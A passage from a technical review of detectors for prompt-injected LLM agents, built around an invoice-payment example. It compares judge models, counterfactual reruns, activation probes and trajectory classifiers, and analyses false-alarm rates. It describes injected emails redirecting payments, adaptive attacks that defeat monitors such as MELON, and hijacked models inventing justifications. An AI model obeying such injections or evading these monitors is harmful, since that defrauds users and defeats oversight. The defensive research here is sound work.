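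The resisted injections are probably also too easy to label. The instructions for generating them required the agent to explain why it was refusing, and the explanations average 54 words. DriftNet labelled all 218 of these steps correctly in the test. A real agent may ignore planted text without mentioning it, as the assistant does in run BFBBB.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) found that a classifier based only on word frequencies reaches an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, so high scores there may largely reflect how Llama wrote the data. Pinjari and Saint-Germain do not claim that DriftNet would work on real agents' logs or against attackers who know about it. They recommend replacing names with placeholders, or splitting the data so that no fictional user appears in both the training and test sets, but have not yet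 reported results with these controls.

### Unusual runs and hijacked runs

Some detectors look for ordinary mistakes. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 63,484 trajectories, half of them correct and half with an inserted error. The errors, none of which involves an attacker, fall into three groups: the agent fails at the task, wastes steps on loops and detours, or carries on when the task is finished or impossible.

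They then trained a four-billion-parameter language model to find the errors. Its F1 score, averaged over normal and faulty runs, was 81.8%, up from 70.4% without the training. It correctly located and described the error in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. The aim is to let an agent return to the point just before its mistake and try again.

This remedy could fail after a hijacking. If the assistant returned to the step before the wrong payment, the attacker's text would still be in its context and could mislead it again. An operator would have to remove the injected text first, so the detector would need to find where it entered as well as where the harm occurred.

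The definition of an error also differs from the one a security team needs. For Liu, Zhang and colleagues, a run is inefficient if a shorter one would have achieved the same result. Suppose the assistant looks up Larkfield in the supplier records, finds that the account matches the invoice and pays. This definition counts the lookup as a wasted step, although it would have exposed a false account number. A hijacked assistant that skips the lookup and pays 9026 produces a shorter run with no loops or detours.

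Whether a run is unusual and whether it is hijacked are separate questions, and the invoice task can produce all four combinations.

| | Usual sequence | Unusual sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The assistant checks the order and pays 4471 | The assistant opens the same email six times, or investigates an amount that looks wrong |
| Hijacked | The assistant checks the order and pays 9026 | The assistant emails the contracts to a stranger |

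A detector trained only on normal runs flags the right-hand column, while the firm wants to know about the bottom row.

Zavrak measured how normal attacked sessions can look. A detector that used only tool names, the lengths of the results and a numerical code for the arguments reached an AUROC of 0.640 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. When the test reused training tasks, the same kind of detector scored 0.898, because it could learn which tools went with which task. Using the content of the arguments and results, one network scored 0.917 on new tasks, and a simpler method that ignored the order of the calls scored 0.975. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the attacked sessions all came from one language model and the clean ones from eight, so a detector could have relied partly on that model's style.

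Even with the content, the network's detection rate depended on what the attacker had changed. It found 86.9% of the attacks that altered both a tool's input and its result, and 81.8% of those that altered only the result. It found 36.8% of those that altered only the input, although the test included only 57 of these. According to Zavrak, this is because replacing one value barely changes the numbers that represent the text. For example, a sentence encoder produces almost the same numbers for a payment of €1,840 to 4471 as for one to 9026.

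DriftNet caught 98.7% of the attacks that AgentDrift classes as parameter manipulation, which seems to contradict this. But Pinjari and Saint-Germain warn that AgentDrift's classes are unreliable, because the generator often turned other kinds of attack into data theft. In 54% of the parameter-manipulation trajectories, the agent passes an outside address to a tool, which the contact features are designed to catch. An altered account number doesn't involve an outside address, so a detector could tell that 9026 is wrong only by comparing it with the supplier records or with something the bookkeeper had said.

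## Checks on whether the user's task explains an action

A detector trained on past runs can raise a false alarm when the bookkeeper asks for something new. Other checks don't need past runs, because they test whether the user's request explains each action. The request to pay Larkfield explains a payment to Larkfield, but not an email that sends customer contracts to a stranger, even if the assistant emails files every day.

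A developer can ask a second language model, called a judge, whether the user's task explains the action. The developer can also rerun the agent with part of its input changed and see whether it still takes the action. Researchers with access to the internals of the agent's model can look there for signs that the model has taken on a new task.

### Language models as judges

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, use a language model to extract every instruction from a conversation, including the agent's own plans and tool calls and any directions in tool results. The user's instructions form a list *T*. For every other instruction *e*, the model estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how much it contributes to each item *t* on the list. Task Shield then adds up the scores:

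*C*(*e*) = Σ *c*(*e*, *t*), over all *t* in *T*

If a tool call's total score is zero, Task Shield blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's tasks. If an instruction in a tool result scores zero, the agent still receives the result, with a warning attached.

The scale allows for steps the user didn't mention. If someone asks an agent to book a meeting room, a call that checks which rooms are free gets a high score, although it doesn't book anything, because the agent needs the result to make the booking. In the invoice example, the search for the Larkfield order would get some credit, and the email with the contracts would get none.

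The payment to 9026 would probably get a high score because it looks like payment of the Larkfield invoice. Jia and colleagues give an example of a wrong argument, in which the user asks for an email to Alice and the agent writes to Bob. A judge can catch that error because the request names Alice, but the bookkeeper's request doesn't name an account.

With GPT-4o as both agent and judge, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest attack tested on AgentDojo from 47.7% to 2.1%. Without an attack, the agent completed 73.2% of tasks with Task Shield and 69.1% without it, but each task ran only once, so the difference could be due to chance. With Task Shield, attacks succeeded most often in the banking setting (6.3%), possibly because a payment to an attacker resembles the payments that users ask for there.

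Task Shield needs only the text of the conversation, but it has to intervene during the run to block anything. For each message, the judge extracts instructions and then scores them. Jia and colleagues don't report a cost per action, but they say the cost of these queries limited them to one benchmark and one family of models.

### What the judge should read

Task Shield reads tool results, so an attacker's text reaches the judge as well as the agent. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of judge is vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but they didn't test any.

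Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice in *LlamaFirewall*, a set of security tools from Meta. Their judge, AlignmentCheck, receives the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the action to assess, but not what the tools returned. The attacker therefore can't address the judge directly through the Larkfield email.

The missing text matters little for detecting the stolen contracts, because the judge still sees a request to pay an invoice, followed by a search for customer contracts and an email to an unknown address. But detecting the changed account number requires that text. The judge sees a payment of €1,840 to an account ending 9026, but not that the invoice gave 4471. Even if the assistant had looked up Larkfield in the supplier records, the judge would see the lookup but not the result. AlignmentCheck is also instructed to treat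 an action as legitimate when in doubt, so it would probably let the payment through.

Hiding observations can also cause false alarms. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, a judge that can't see the list may find no reason for any of the actions.

The attacker's text can still reach the judge indirectly, through the agent's reasoning. Chennabasappa and colleagues include the reasoning in the judge's input because agents often reveal the problem there, for example by writing that they are transferring money because a website told them to. *AttriGuard* warns that a hijacked model can also invent a justification for its actions. If the Larkfield email convinced the assistant that the supplier had changed banks, the assistant would state the new account as a fact in its reasoning, and the judge would have nothing to check it against. Meta addresses this by first scanning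 the judge's input for known injection phrases, but the scan wouldn't catch a plausible statement about a bank account.

Meta tested AlignmentCheck on stored AgentDojo runs from ten models, so the method can work from a log alone. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, it flagged about 84% of the successful attacks, reducing the attack success rate from 17.6% to 2.9%. It also flagged about one in ten of the clean runs that had succeeded, so the share of completed tasks fell from 47.7% to 43.1%. On Meta's own benchmark of 300 clean and 300 attacked scenarios, the same model detected over 83% of hijackings with a false-positive rate of 2.5%, which would still produce many false alarms where attacks are rare.

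Checking each action requires a call to a large model, and the two example checks that Meta published took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. Smaller models were cheaper but flagged so many legitimate actions that the agents completed far fewer tasks.

A judge can also check new text against its own notes on what the user wanted. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) tests this approach and reports that no attack succeeded, even when the attacker could read the judge's feedback and notes.

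*ATBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if a finished run was safe or unsafe from its whole trajectory, including the observations. A language model generated the trajectories. *StepGuard* (2026), which tests guard models on the same benchmark, describes further labels for the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the real-world harm. In two cases that *ATBench* discusses, all four judges correctly called the run unsafe, but none gave the right detailed diagnosis. Without that diagnosis, an operator can't tell whether to block a sender or fix the agent.

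### Rerunning the agent without the request

A counterfactual test avoids asking anyone for an opinion. It changes one part of the agent's input and observes whether the action changes too.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends mainly on the injected text. If *u* is the user's request, *a*ₜ the next action, and the rest of the history consists of earlier actions and observations, then in a successful attack

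*p*(*a*ₜ | *u*, earlier actions, observations) ≈ *p*(*a*ₜ | observations)

The same action should therefore appear even if the agent never sees the request.

Before the agent executes a proposed tool call, MELON runs the same model a second time on all the observations so far, but without the agent's earlier actions. For this second run, it replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. MELON keeps a list of the tool calls proposed in the second run and stops the agent if it proposes a call that closely resembles one on the list.

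The list lets MELON match actions that the two runs take at different steps. The real assistant may search for the Larkfield order before it pays, while the second run has no invoice to deal with and may go straight to the attacker's task. MELON keeps the second run's payment on the list and compares it with the real assistant's payment a step later.

The next table shows what would probably happen in the invoice example.

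| What the email contains | Call by the real assistant | Call in the second run | MELON's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to find the customer contracts | Search for the contracts | The same search | Correct alarm |
| An instruction to pay 9026 | Payment to 9026 | Payment to 9026 | Correct alarm |
| A false statement that Larkfield now uses 9026 | Payment to 9026 | None | Missed attack |
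| Only the genuine invoice, as a list of figures | Payment to 4471 | None | No alarm, correctly |
| Only the genuine invoice, with "please pay" | Payment to 4471 | Payment to 4471 | False alarm |

In the last row, the expected payment depends on the email. The bookkeeper wants the assistant to follow the instruction in the invoice, and the second run includes the same instruction but no indication that the bookkeeper wants it followed. MELON's response to a payment therefore depends on how the email is worded, not on who receives the money.

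A resisted injection could also cause a false alarm. Suppose the email tells the assistant to pay account 9026, but the assistant correctly pays 4471. The second run might still propose a payment to 9026. MELON compares short descriptions of the calls with a sentence encoder, which could treat two payments that differ only in the account number as a match.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Averaged over four kinds of attack, it reduced the attacks' success rate from 16.1% to 0.2%. When there was no attack, it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed, from 80.4% to 68.0%. MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 tasks, and in all nine the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks. That is reasonable when the source is a to-do list on a public website, but some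 necessary tasks, such as paying a firm's invoices, require acting on what outsiders write.

Repeating the user's request to the agent during the task recovered much of the lost utility, raising task completion to 76.3% with an attack success rate of 0.3%. Of the 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, 73% succeeded through the agent's reply, which MELON doesn't check.

The method requires querying the model again, but not access to its internals. It roughly doubles the number of model calls, though the second run can happen in parallel with the first, which limits the delay.

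Zhu and colleagues also derive a mathematical guarantee for a version that uses *n* different neutral tasks and averages the results. Let *μ* be the average similarity between the two runs' calls in clean cases and *θ* the threshold for an alarm. If *μ* is below *θ*, the chance of a false alarm is at most

exp(−2*n*(*θ* − *μ*)²)

A similar formula gives an upper bound on the chance of missing an attack. With *μ* = 0.3, *θ* = 0.5 and 100 neutral tasks, the bound is about 0.03%. But the formula assumes the 100 results are independent, and the same model is likely to make the same mistakes across 100 runs on the same email. In the last row of the table, for example, the model might pay the invoice in most runs.

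### Rerunning it with the outside text weakened

*AttriGuard* keeps the user's request in the second run but changes the observations. It aims to preserve the facts in outside text while preventing that text from directing the agent. A language model turns structured data into prose and commands into descriptions. For example, an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text calls for sending it. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons in the text for taking an action.

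The quantity that *AttriGuard* would ideally measure is how much the original wording increases the probability of a tool call *c*:

*E*(*c*) = log *p*(*c* | original observations) − log *p*(*c* | weakened observations)

A large *E* means the outside text is driving the call. Commercial models often don't provide these probabilities, so the system checks whether the call also appears in the second run. If the same tool appears with different arguments, a judge compares the two calls with the user's request. A call that fails the test doesn't run, and the agent receives a warning.

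The second run copies all the agent's earlier actions, so a harmless difference at step 2 can't grow into a completely different run by step 6. The real agent still uses the original observations. In a test with no attack, the share of tasks it completed fell from 70.6% to 61.8% when it used the weakened text instead.

In the stolen-contracts example, the assistant in the second run would read that a text contains a request for customer contracts, but its own task would still be to pay Larkfield. It would probably continue with the invoice instead of searching for contracts, so the original search would fail the test. Unlike MELON, *AttriGuard* should also allow a genuine payment, because the second run keeps the request to pay Larkfield.

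The outcome for the payment to 9026 is less certain. The rewriting preserves facts, so the weakened email still contains the false account number, and the second run may use it too. If the second run pays 4471 instead, the judge has to choose between two payments that both fit the request, without seeing the earlier tool results or the supplier records. *AttriGuard* excludes cases in which the user lets outside text fully determine a critical argument, as in the request to use "the account number in the email".

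With those cases removed, none of the four standard attacks tested on AgentDojo succeeded against *AttriGuard* with any of the four models. Without an attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed more tasks with the defence than without it (67.4% compared with 57.6%), but Llama 3.3 70B completed fewer (54.4% compared with 59.8%). Long tasks are harder for the method because every legitimate call has to pass the test. Llama's losses were largest in the travel setting, where some tasks took up to 18 calls.

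The paper also reports attacks adapted to each defence, using a random sample of 61 cases and up to 200 attempts per case. These are the results for Gemini, which took 11.5 seconds per task without a defence. PromptArmor is a filter that asks a language model to delete injected instructions.

| Defence | Standard attack success | Adaptive attack success | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 6.7 s |
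| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 21.1 s |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 16.6 s |
| *AttriGuard* | 0% | 6.6% | 32.4 s |

MELON went from stopping every attack to stopping fewer than one in five. With 500 attempts, the success rate against it rose to 90.2%, while the rate against *AttriGuard* stayed at 6.6%. The gap between these two counterfactual tests is probably real, because the attacker knew how each defence worked and could see which calls it had blocked. However, a team testing its own defence may miss its worst weaknesses, and 6.6% represents only four successful attacks in 61 cases.

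All the successful attacks on *AttriGuard* had the same goal of making the agent visit a particular website. Visiting a website can pass for a normal step in looking something up, so the agent may do it even after the rewriting. An attacker who wants money from an invoice task has a similar advantage, because the user has asked for a payment.

A task took about three times as long with this defence as without one, because the defence rewrites each new observation, runs the agent again and sometimes consults the judge. This was still much faster than CaMeL, which took 165 seconds in the same tests.

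*CausalArmor* (2026) uses a related test that removes one piece of untrusted text at a time and measures how much the agent's action depends on it. In the invoice example, removing the attacker's lines would change the account from 9026 back to 4471, so the test could identify the lines responsible. But removing the genuine invoice from a clean run would also change the payment. A strong influence shows where a value came from, but someone still has to decide whether that source should be allowed to supply it.

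### Looking inside the model

All the methods above work with text. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, looked instead at activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. Their system, TaskTracker, records the activations after the model has read the user's request, and again after it has also read a piece of outside text. With *h* for the activations at the last token, *u* for the request and *o* for the outside text, it calculates

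Δ = *h*(*u*, *o*) − *h*(*u*)

A linear probe, a simple classifier, then takes a weighted sum of the numbers in Δ to predict whether the text has introduced a new task. Subtracting the earlier activations lets the same probe work for many user requests.

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran their experiments on questions about documents, not on agents with tools. They inserted extra tasks into some of the documents and trained probes on six open models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. At the best layer of each model, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on test data that included malicious instructions, although the training data contained none.

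The signal was about equally strong whether or not the model carried out the injected task. TaskTracker therefore detects that the model has registered an instruction, which doesn't mean the agent has been hijacked. It would flag the run BFBBB, in which the assistant reads the planted lines and still pays the right account. This is acceptable when choosing what to examine more closely, but it would be a poor way to count successful attacks.

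Abdelnabi and colleagues regard any instruction that comes from data, even a harmless one, as a security failure. By that standard, a genuine invoice that asks for payment could trigger an alarm. A false statement about Larkfield's bank might not, because it doesn't give the model a new task.

TaskTracker needs access to the model's internals, so a firm that uses a closed model through an online service can't run it. Otherwise, it takes little compute. The model has to process the request once alone and once with the outside text, but it doesn't have to generate any text, and the probe itself adds almost no compute.

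Abdelnabi and colleagues were unsure whether the probes respond to the meaning of a new task or only to a change in the structure of the text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) criticises the evaluation for training and testing within the same group of datasets, which leaves open how well the probes work on new ones. The original paper does include one harder test, on a private collection with longer documents, several languages and synthetic emails. Without retraining, the probes' AUROC fell to 0.934, below the 0.959 of a commercial text classifier. After retraining on similar data, it rose to 0.989.

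Kale and Vishwanath (October 2026) showed in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that high scores can be misleading. They studied probes on six open models running AgentDojo's agents. The usual test compares moments when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the text lengths, with nothing from inside the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on this test.

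Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with the same moment in a clean run. In the invoice example, this would mean comparing the Larkfield email with and without the planted lines. At the default threshold, a typical probe flagged 80% of the moments from clean runs and 98% of harmless notices in the same format as an attack.

Adding such cases to the training data reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. In applications absent from the training data, the new probes flagged only 6% of the clean moments, but they missed more attacks. They flagged 58% of injections written as plain text, compared with 95% for the ordinary probes.

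These were ordinary probes of a single moment, whereas TaskTracker compares before and after. The subtraction should remove much of the effect of position, and Abdelnabi and colleagues used documents of different lengths to reduce the effect of length. Formatting could still distort TaskTracker's results, since an injected block changes the format of the outside text as well as its meaning.

Attackers can also target a probe directly. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe caught 100% of injections at first, but 47.5% when the attack was optimised against the probe.

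## Why most alerts are false and detectors fail on new tools

A detector that scores well in a published test may still be of little use to the bookkeeper's firm. Half of the test runs may be hijackings, while almost none of the firm's sessions are. The firm's agent may also use tools that weren't in the detector's training data. In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues measured how much these differences matter.

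### How researchers test detectors

They first audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read an agent's trajectory, including TraceAegis, DriftNet, Trajectory Guard, TrajAD and LlamaFirewall. In test sets that mixed normal runs with attacks or other anomalies, the anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the data. None of the eleven teams tested how changing that share would affect their results, and six didn't test their detector on data from a second source. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed some detectors.

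Abbasi and colleagues then ran tests of their own with these detectors:

- Behaviour model: a simple statistical classifier that uses ten features of a run, such as the number of steps and the average length of the tool results, but no tool names.
- Combined model: the same classifier, which also counts how often the agent called each tool.
- Sequence network: a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten features.
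- Rebuilt DriftNet: a reconstruction from the published description, because the original code isn't public.
- Word-frequency classifier: a model that reads the full text of every step, including any injected text.
- AlignmentCheck: Meta's judge, which sees the user's request and the agent's actions but not the tool results. It ran once with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and once with the commercial model Claude Sonnet 5.5.

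The data came from AgentDrift and from stored AgentDojo runs of five older models. Of the AgentDojo runs, 392 were clean, 2,294 were hijacked and 4,987 were attacked without success.

A detector raises an alert when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. If researchers choose the threshold after seeing the test results, the detector looks better than it would be in use. Abbasi and colleagues therefore set each trained detector's threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked runs in the training data, and kept it fixed for the test. For AlignmentCheck they mainly used Meta's rule, which flags a run if the judge flags any step.

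### Precision when hijackings are rare

Suppose a firm checks *N* sessions and hijackings make up a share π of them. A detector with recall *R* and false-positive rate *F* raises *N*π*R* true alerts and *N*(1 − π)*F* false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

On AgentDrift, the combined model had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77.1% and a false-positive rate of 19.2%. At those rates, if 200 of 10,000 sessions were hijacked (a prevalence of 2%), it would raise about 154 true alerts (0.771 × 200) and 1,882 false ones (0.192 × 9,800). Its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one, and it would miss about 46 hijackings.

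AUROC does not show this because it compares one hijacked run with one clean run at a time, so its value is the same whether hijackings make up half of all sessions or one in a million.

The alerts are useful because the firm would find 154 hijackings by checking the 2,036 flagged sessions, but only about 41 by checking the same number at random. But if each alert took five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 170 hours.

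The next table applies the same calculation to the other detectors, using their results on AgentDrift.

| Detector | AUROC | Hijackings found, of 200 | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 159 | 2,783 | 5.4% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 154 | 1,882 | 7.6% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 136 | 441 | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 169 | 2,166 | 7.3% |
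| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 175 | 3,067 | 5.4% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.999 | 153 | 0 | 100% |

The word-frequency classifier achieves perfect precision more by picking up on how a language model wrote the AgentDrift data than by detecting hijacking. Of the other detectors, only the sequence network has precision above 10%, partly because it misses more attacks.

For half of the alerts to be correct, the true and false alerts have to be equal in number, which requires

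*F* = π*R* / (1 − π)

At a prevalence of 2%, the combined model would need a false-positive rate of 1.6%, less than a tenth of its actual rate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would need a false-positive rate of 0.08%, and with its actual rate, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

Even a prevalence of 2% may be far too high. Abbasi and colleagues calculated results for prevalences from 1% to 10%, and the size of their test set determined the lower limit. The developer in the earlier example had two hijackings among 10 million tasks a day. A detector that flagged only one clean session in a thousand would give that developer about 10,000 false alerts a day.

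Security researchers have long known about this problem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. People who judge the result by the test's accuracy alone commit the base-rate fallacy.

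Axelsson then considered a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector flagged every affected record and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be correct. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% would be. Missing some affected records matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be correct if the detector caught only 70% of the affected records. Axelsson therefore called the false-alarm rate the limiting factor.

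It is less certain how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, and thought that most operators would stop trusting a system well before half of its alarms were false. No one had done such experiments in computer security at the time. Approval fatigue among Claude Code's users suggests that the concern applies to agents too.

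### Hard negatives and resisted injections

The combined model's precision of 7.6% also depends on which clean runs are in the test. Hard negatives, which are legitimate runs that resemble attacks, made up 27% of AgentDrift's clean test runs. The combined model flagged 38.7% of the hard negatives and 11.8% of the ordinary clean runs. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if every clean run were ordinary and 3.9% if every one were a hard negative.

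A firm can't easily tell where in this range it would fall. An accounts department might be near the bottom, since its ordinary mail often includes payment demands, audit requests and changed bank details. A vendor that tested the same detector on less alarming material, with the same number of attacks, could report triple the precision.

Detectors also flag some injections that the agent resisted, which adds to the false alerts as models improve. On AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck flagged 6.3% of the runs in which the attack had failed when it used Claude, and 21.2% when it used Llama. If an agent followed one injection in 500, roughly the rate that Anthropic reported for single attempts against Opus 5, there would be 499 resisted injections for every hijacking, and the Claude version would flag about 31 of them. A security team might welcome some of these alerts because they show that someone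 is attacking the firm, but they would make it harder to find the one session in which money had gone missing.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts only if they score lower than the true ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of safety monitor and dataset, covering unsafe behaviour in general as well as hijacking. Between 39% and 58% of the alarms concerned safe runs, and no cut-off on the monitors' scores cleanly separated these from the true alarms. Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to pick out the likely false alarms. When reviewers looked at only 5% of the alarms, the model found a third more false ones than the best existing method they compared it with. This makes the review queue easier to sort but doesn't shorten it, since no alarms are removed.

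### False alarms over many steps

A detector that checks every step has more chances to be wrong about a run. If it raises a false alarm on a share *f* of clean steps, and its errors are independent, the formula for repeated attacks also gives the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of *m* steps:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

If a detector raises a false alarm on 1% of clean steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% over the five steps of the clean invoice run and 39% over a 50-step task. To keep that chance at 1% over 50 steps, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean step in 5,000.

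AlignmentCheck with Llama flagged 22.1% of AgentDrift's clean runs, which average a little over five steps. If its errors were independent across steps, its false-alarm rate would be about 4.5% per step, and it would flag nine in ten clean runs of 50 steps.

This estimate is probably too high because real errors aren't independent. Whatever confuses a detector at one step is usually still there at the next. If a genuine Larkfield email mentions an urgent audit, a detector that misreads it at step 2 is likely to misread it again at steps 3 and 4, while a run without such an email may never trigger an alarm. False alarms are therefore concentrated in fewer runs. In the extreme case, the detector is wrong about every step of 1% of clean runs and never wrong about the rest, so the share of clean runs with a false alarm stays at 1% however long the task is.

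In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) measured how false alarms add up over a conversation. One agent repeatedly asked another to reveal a secret, and before each call a probe inside the second agent's model predicted whether it would give in. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in harmless conversations. If the errors had been independent, about 69% of these conversations would have contained an alarm. The actual figure was 59% because the errors clustered. A system that stopped the agent at every alarm would still have interrupted most of the harmless conversations.

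A better model can reduce false alerts much more. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested language models that check a trace for errors one step at a time, counting the trace as flagged if the model objected to any step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about 82% of the clean traces, while Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3%.

Developers can also control false alarms for the whole run instead of for each step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that a monitor raises an alarm at any point in a safe run. Developers can limit this risk simply by recording the highest score in each of many clean runs, then choosing a threshold that only 2% of these scores exceed. This works however the errors within a run are related, because each run counts once. *E-valuator* (2025) offers a statistical test that keeps this risk below a chosen level while the agent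 is still working, without assuming that scores at different steps are independent.

But a higher threshold also misses more attacks, and it keeps false alarms low only if future runs resemble the clean ones that the developer used to set it. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts when an agent operating a computer will fail at its task. After the agent's planner was switched to a more advanced model, the monitor's false-alarm rate tripled at the old threshold. Task failures aren't hijackings, but a firm that upgrades its assistant's model would have the same reason to recheck its threshold.

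### Tools the detector has not seen

Suppose the firm changes banks, and the new bank's software replaces `make_payment` with `submit_transfer`. The bookkeeper's task is the same, but the new name doesn't appear in the old logs used to train the detector. Abbasi and colleagues define "tool coverage" as the share of tool calls that use a tool found in the training data. They lowered it gradually by hiding tool names in the AgentDrift test runs and leaving everything else unchanged.

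| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The sequence network is the best of the three detectors and the behaviour model the worst when every tool is known, but the order reverses when none are. The change happens when known tools make up somewhere between 78% and 48% of the calls. A firm that chose its detector by testing with familiar tools could therefore end up with the worst one after replacing half its software.

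The combined model counts calls to each tool it knows, so a run with only new tools gives it a row of zeros. It then has to rely on its ten behavioural features. Because it learned the weights for those features alongside the tool counts, it ranks these runs less well than a model trained without the counts. When Abbasi and colleagues left out a whole domain of AgentDrift, such as banking, the row of zeros also multiplied the estimated odds of a hijacking by between five and seven in every run, clean or not.

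The sequence network uses the same code for every unknown tool. That code never appeared in training, so the network learned nothing about it, and its effect on the score is more or less arbitrary.

This part of the problem is easy to fix. The researchers retrained the sequence network with a random fifth of the tool names replaced by the code for unknown tools, a technique called dropout, so the network had to learn to work without some of the names. Its AUROC was 0.943 with all tools known and 0.794 with none, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. A similar change to the combined model brought it almost level with the behaviour model.

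With dropout, the sequence network scored much better than before in the five domains absent from training, but still slightly below the behaviour model in each.

DriftNet's design avoids the problem because its sentence encoder can place a new tool name near similar words it was trained on. The rebuilt version reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 in every domain left out of training. But its threshold didn't carry over to those domains. The false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in the medical, coding and web domains. Recall fell instead in the other two, to 34.5% in banking and 62.0% in email. A team that tracked only the number of alerts might mistake few alerts in banking for few attacks.

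The researchers also tried resetting thresholds without labels, by choosing the threshold that restored the usual number of alerts on 200 runs from the new domain. This lowered the combined model's average false-positive rate to between 22% and 31%, which is still high. With the same method at a prevalence of 2%, the sequence network found only 12% to 27% of the hijackings.

Sommer and Paxson warned about this kind of failure in 2010. They argued that a system looking for unusual network activity can't rely on the closed-world assumption common in machine learning, which is that the training data covers everything the system will encounter later.

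### From one benchmark to another

A detector that has learned what hijacking looks like should recognise it in a different collection. Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. To check that AgentDojo's hijackings were detectable, they also trained the same detectors on some AgentDojo user tasks and tested them on others. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
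|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Rebuilt DriftNet | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors in the middle column did better than guessing. At its AgentDrift threshold, the combined model flagged 22.4% of the clean AgentDojo runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones.

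Unfamiliar tools are part of the explanation, since only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift. They can't be all of it, because the rebuilt DriftNet and the word-frequency classifier performed well on new tools within AgentDrift. The two collections also differ in the way the runs were produced, the text of the attacks and the definition of a successful attack, and the study can't separate these causes.

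AlignmentCheck did transfer, reaching an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama and 0.934 with Claude without being trained on either collection. The judge checks whether each action serves the user's request, regardless of what tool results look like, which may be closer to the definition of a hijacking. That could explain the result, but the study wasn't designed to test it. Meta had also evaluated the judge's instructions on AgentDojo, so AgentDojo may be a favourable test.

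Even a detector that ranked runs well could produce mostly false alerts. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17.3% of the clean ones. In the example of 10,000 sessions, those rates would produce 180 true alerts and about 1,695 false ones, a precision of 9.6%.

Claude did much better on AgentDojo, where it flagged 88.3% of the hijacked runs and only 3.8% of the clean ones, for a precision of 32%. That is about two false alerts for every true one, which a security team could probably handle. Some of the false alerts came from Claude refusing to give a verdict, which the software counts as a flag. The precision estimate is rough, because 3.8% of 392 clean runs is only about 15, and its margin of error runs from 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, the same judge with the same model flagged 31.3% of the clean runs, and its precision was 5.4%. Nobody could have predicted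 one result from the other, so the firm would have to measure the false-alert rate on its own sessions.

### Clues left by the way the data was made

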